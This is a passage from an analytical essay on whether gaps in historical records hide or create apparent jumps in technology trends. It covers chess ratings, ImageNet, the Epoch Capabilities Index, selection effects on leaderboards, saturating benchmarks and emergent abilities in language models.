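| 3rd, 8th, 13th, 18th, 23rd | 65, 74 and 96 years |
| 4th, 9th, 14th, 19th, 24th | 26, 73 and 96 years |
| 5th, 10th, 15th, 20th, 25th | 70, 95 and 125 years |

All 15 ships now count as discontinuities, and three of the five series contain a large discontinuity that isn't in the full data. This is mainly because the growth in ship size was accelerating, and acceleration during a gap looks like a jump.

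In this trial, the formula alone therefore has a false-positive rate of 60% for large jumps. The robustness test would probably remove most of these false positives, since few researchers would call two to four points a well-established trend. Five overlapping versions of one series are far too few for a general estimate, and a series with steady exponential growth would produce no false jumps.

The main limit of a deletion test is that its result depends on the type of series. The result applies to an old technology only if its progress resembled that of the newer one and its records disappeared in much the same way as the test deletes data. Random deletion is easy to program but unrealistic, because owners melted down broken machines and chroniclers ignored unremarkable ones. A realistic test would delete unimpressive results more often than famous ones, and would try several loss patterns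 to see how much the answer changes.

No published test of this kind seems to exist for technology trends, though Romer's reconstruction of unemployment figures and the simulations of incomplete fossil records apply the same idea in other fields. Estimating the detection rate directly would require enough densely recorded series that contain a real large jump, and these would be difficult to find. A researcher could instead add an artificial jump of, say, 150 years to a smooth series such as particle accelerator energies, then check how often the jump can still be detected after the deletions.

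## Does the record of AI progress have the same gaps?

The AI Impacts study covers two areas of AI, computer chess and image recognition, and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. Computer chess, like particle accelerators, has a smooth and densely recorded history, with more than three decades of ratings. The image recognition result is based on just three annual contests.

### Chess ratings and AlexNet

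AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program from 1984 to 2018 on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The association plays programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware and rates them by their results. Because the record has one value a year, the rating would have to rise at eleven times its earlier rate between two values to show a ten-year jump. A stall between those values could make a real jump look smaller by at most one year of progress, so gaps are unlikely to have affected the result.

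The largest jump was four years, in 2008, and part of it came from a change in the test. The association introduced faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3. The average program on the list gained 120 points then. The Swedish record also jumped by roughly 120 points more than other rating lists did, and at least two of those lists had kept their old hardware.

The series still has gaps. It starts 33 years after Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game. It also excludes Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, much as the official air speed record excluded aircraft launched from a bomber. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them. A longer version, Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), relies partly on figures extracted from video by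 hand.

The image recognition series is much thinner. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs label photographs and the score is the share they get wrong. The best entry mislabelled 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%, and many researchers date the current era of AI from this result. On the raw error rate, the jump is:

D = (25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

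The rate of 2.4 points a year comes from a single year's improvement. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous" and tries two other scales, on which halving a small error counts for more. The last column below shows what would have happened if the 2011 winner had been slightly worse:

| Scale | Jump with the actual 2011 result (25.8%) | Jump if the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27% |
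|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 8 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 10 years |
| One divided by the error rate | 6 years | 14 years |

If one earlier entry had differed by 1.2 percentage points, AlexNet would have been a moderate discontinuity on two of the three scales. On the first scale, no program could have been a moderate discontinuity, because even one that made no mistakes would have gained only 25.8 points, or 25.8 / 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years of progress.

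A longer series would help, but there is no simple way to get one. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, a similar contest, Pascal VOC, ran from 2005. It used different images, so its error rates can't just be added to the front of the ImageNet series. The same page gives AlexNet's error as 15.3%, apparently for an entry trained on extra images. Using that figure would raise the three estimates to about 3, 5 and 7 years.

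### Deleting records from a capability index

Short series are normal in AI. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to stop being useful within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into one longer series, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability from overlapping results. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

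The index is recent and dense enough for a small deletion test of the kind described earlier. These are all the record scores from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in Epoch AI's table of September 2026, with each jump measured against the average rate since GPT-4:

| Model | Release | Score | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | No verdict |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.51 | No verdict |
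| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.61 | 3.2 years |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 0.8 years |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | 0.4 years |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 2.0 years |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 0.6 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | None |

Now suppose that only the first two models and the last one had survived. Claude 3 Opus came 0.96 years after GPT-4 and scored 0.32 points more, so the previous rate is 0.332 points a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 1.08 years later:

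D = (144.63 − 126.51) / 0.332 − 1.08 ≈ 53 years

Deleting five records makes a model that was on trend look like a discontinuity of half a century. The gap this leaves is only about a year long, but progress during it was about 50 times as fast as in the year before.

The size of this false jump also depends on which edition of the index we use, because Epoch re-estimates all the scores whenever it adds data. In an earlier edition, GPT-4 scored 125.8, Claude 3 Opus 126.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.9, which gives a jump of about 15 years. No score differed by more than 0.6 points between the editions, but the scores of the two earliest models are so close that these small revisions changed the rate of improvement between them by a factor of more than three.

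Epoch's margins of error are far wider than that. Its 90% interval for GPT-4 is about 121 to 130. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, which charts a later edition of the index from November 2026, puts GPT-4 at 122. If we use that value and keep the other two the same, the 53 years become less than three. A researcher applying AI Impacts' robustness test would surely reject a trend this uncertain.

Records now arrive much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, with leaders staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Progress during a seven-week gap would have to be about 75 times as fast as before to create a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

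The index is weakest at its beginning. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI left out models from before 2023 at launch because it had few results for them and thought noisy estimates could mislead. This makes it hard to judge how large a jump GPT-4 was. The best earlier model in the September table is Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 16.5 points less. That gap is more than a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, but the table contains nothing from before February 2023, so it may be missing a better earlier model.

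The missing years also affect claims about acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the index back to December 2021 and finds that the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. In the September table, the record rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 and April 2024, so most of the progress behind the 8-point figure must have come with GPT-4 or before it. If GPT-4 was a jump followed by a year-long stall, a straight line fitted through the whole period would hide both.

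Even a perfect record of AI progress might contain no discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, because the trend is so steep. At 14 points a year, a jump of ten years' progress would be about 140 points, more than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in Epoch's table. An AI model could change what people use computers for and still be only a year or two ahead of trend. The absence of ten-year jumps is therefore much weaker evidence of smooth progress for AI than it would be for bridges.

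### Developers choose what to publish

Some of the scores in the index come from the companies that built the models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might pick benchmarks on which their models do well. It tries to offset this by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It also tests the most advanced models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is spottier. This matters little for a record series but is a problem for anyone comparing models of different sizes.

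Independent leaderboards can also have a selection problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many private versions and withdraw the ones that did badly. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to most voters.

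Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score even if the attempts are all equally good. Suppose 27 versions of a model have the same true rating, and the votes measure each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If the developer tested only one version of its previous model, about 20 points of the apparent progress between the two models would come from the number of attempts.

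The leaderboard's operators rejected much of this. They said that any developer could test models before release, and that doing so helps developers find the version people like best. They also said that they publish only the released version's rating, and that the paper's simulation of the advantage was flawed. New votes after a release would remove the 20 points of luck in the example. If the versions really differed, though, some advantage would remain, because a company that tries 27 versions will usually find a better one than a company that tries two. The winning version would then have a real lead in how well it pleases the site's voters.

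The test set-up can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with the testers' standard software and 97% with software that its developer designed for it. Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. A series that used the standard software up to one date and a developer's software afterwards would gain 37 points on that date without any change in the model, as the chess ratings did when the test computers changed.

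Safety filters create another version of this problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how evaluators handled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refuses some prompts sent through its programming interface. Evaluators could count each refusal as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One evaluator, Artificial Analysis, used the older model on roughly 8% of its tasks. Two careful testers could therefore publish scores several points apart for the same model.

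A related model, Claude Mythos 5, had no independent scores because Anthropic never released it to the public. Unreleased models are missing from the record of AI progress, much as secret wartime flights are missing from the official air speed record. If a company improves a model privately in several steps and publishes only the last, outsiders see one large jump.

Outsiders occasionally see part of a company's internal data. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR found that the company's models had gained about 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most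 informative, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement.

Globaia reports that two explanations of this change fit the scores equally well, a one-time jump and a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Sparse data created the same difficulty for older technologies, but here the observations are recent and fairly frequent. Scores from later models should help to distinguish the two explanations.

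### Benchmarks that run out

Unlike bridge length, a test score has a maximum. Epoch AI points out that when scores are close to zero or 100%, models of very different ability get similar results. A jump far beyond the ability needed for a perfect score therefore looks no larger than one that just reaches it, and a jump between models that both score near zero may not appear at all.

The real ceiling can be lower than 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, no longer measured coding ability properly. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly but failed those tests would score about 84%, and the record on Globaia's chart is 83%.

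OpenAI's second finding means that scores can also be too high. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so they may have reproduced answers that they could not have worked out. Part of a rise in the record could therefore come from what developers happened to include in their training data, and we can't tell from the published scores how large that part is.

Retiring a benchmark ends its series, although its results can remain in use elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists SWE-bench Verified among the 59 benchmarks in its index, along with old versions of a mathematics test that Epoch has since corrected. Keeping flawed tests carries their errors into the combined score, but removing them would reduce the overlap between old and new models. Because Epoch uses many benchmarks, flaws in any one of them have less effect on the score. The fifth version of the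 Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scored only the newest models, so Globaia could no longer use it to chart progress since 2023 and had to switch to Epoch's index.

METR's measure has no percentage ceiling. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for the task. By April 2026, the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours, but METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current 228 tasks, only 5 of which take 16 hours or longer.

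With five tasks, luck has a large effect. A model that would succeed at half of all such tasks has a 38% chance of solving at least four of the five or at most one. If the next model could handle tasks of 160 hours, the suite would have almost no tasks that could distinguish it from a model that could manage 20 hours. Once METR had enough longer tasks, all the progress made in the meantime might appear at once, dated to the first model tested on them.

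### Sudden abilities and single training runs

Studies of how ability grows with the size of a model can have gaps between sizes, much as a time series can have gaps between dates. Large language models are expensive to train, so developers usually make only a few sizes of each. GPT-3, from 2020, came in eight sizes, and the largest was more than 13 times as big as the second largest.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. The paper called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If this happens often, a developer's next model could do something unexpected and perhaps dangerous even if it is only slightly larger.

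*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model gets no credit unless all ten are right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will answer about 0.1% of the questions correctly. At 80% per digit, it reaches 11%, and at 95% it reaches 60%. Most of the gain in the score comes in the second step, even though accuracy per digit improved more in the first. On a test of a hundred questions, a model with 50% accuracy per digit would probably score zero, so the test would show none of its progress up to that point.

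When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its scores improved much more smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit on a question.

The objection doesn't cover every case. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even with scoring methods that give partial credit. A jump in an all-or-nothing score can also matter in practice, since someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is almost right. The choice of scoring method depends on whether we want to predict the change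 or describe its consequences.

Later work looked at a different gap, the small number of training runs at each size. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. Zhao, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models at each size, changing only the random seed that sets those starting numbers. They tested whether each model could handle longer sequences than it was trained on, in tasks that included counting and addition.

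The results often fell into two clusters, with some runs learning the task and others mostly failing. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs changed gradually. But a series with one run per size could look smooth or abrupt, depending on the seeds. The researchers found related patterns when they measured groups of language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

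A hypothetical example shows how easily this can mislead. Suppose five sizes of model have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a task, and a developer trains one of each. The results have a 57% chance of showing a single clean switch, with every model up to some size failing and every larger one succeeding. A hundred runs at each size would show the steady rise in the chance of success.

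The new ability is still real, however gradually the odds of learning it improved, and a company that releases a model with the ability has released the ability too. But the model size at which the ability appeared is partly luck, and another training run might have produced it at a smaller or larger size. Researchers can measure this variation in small models by training more of them. The largest models cost far too much for that, so every point at the top of a chart of AI progress may be one result from a range that nobody has measured.
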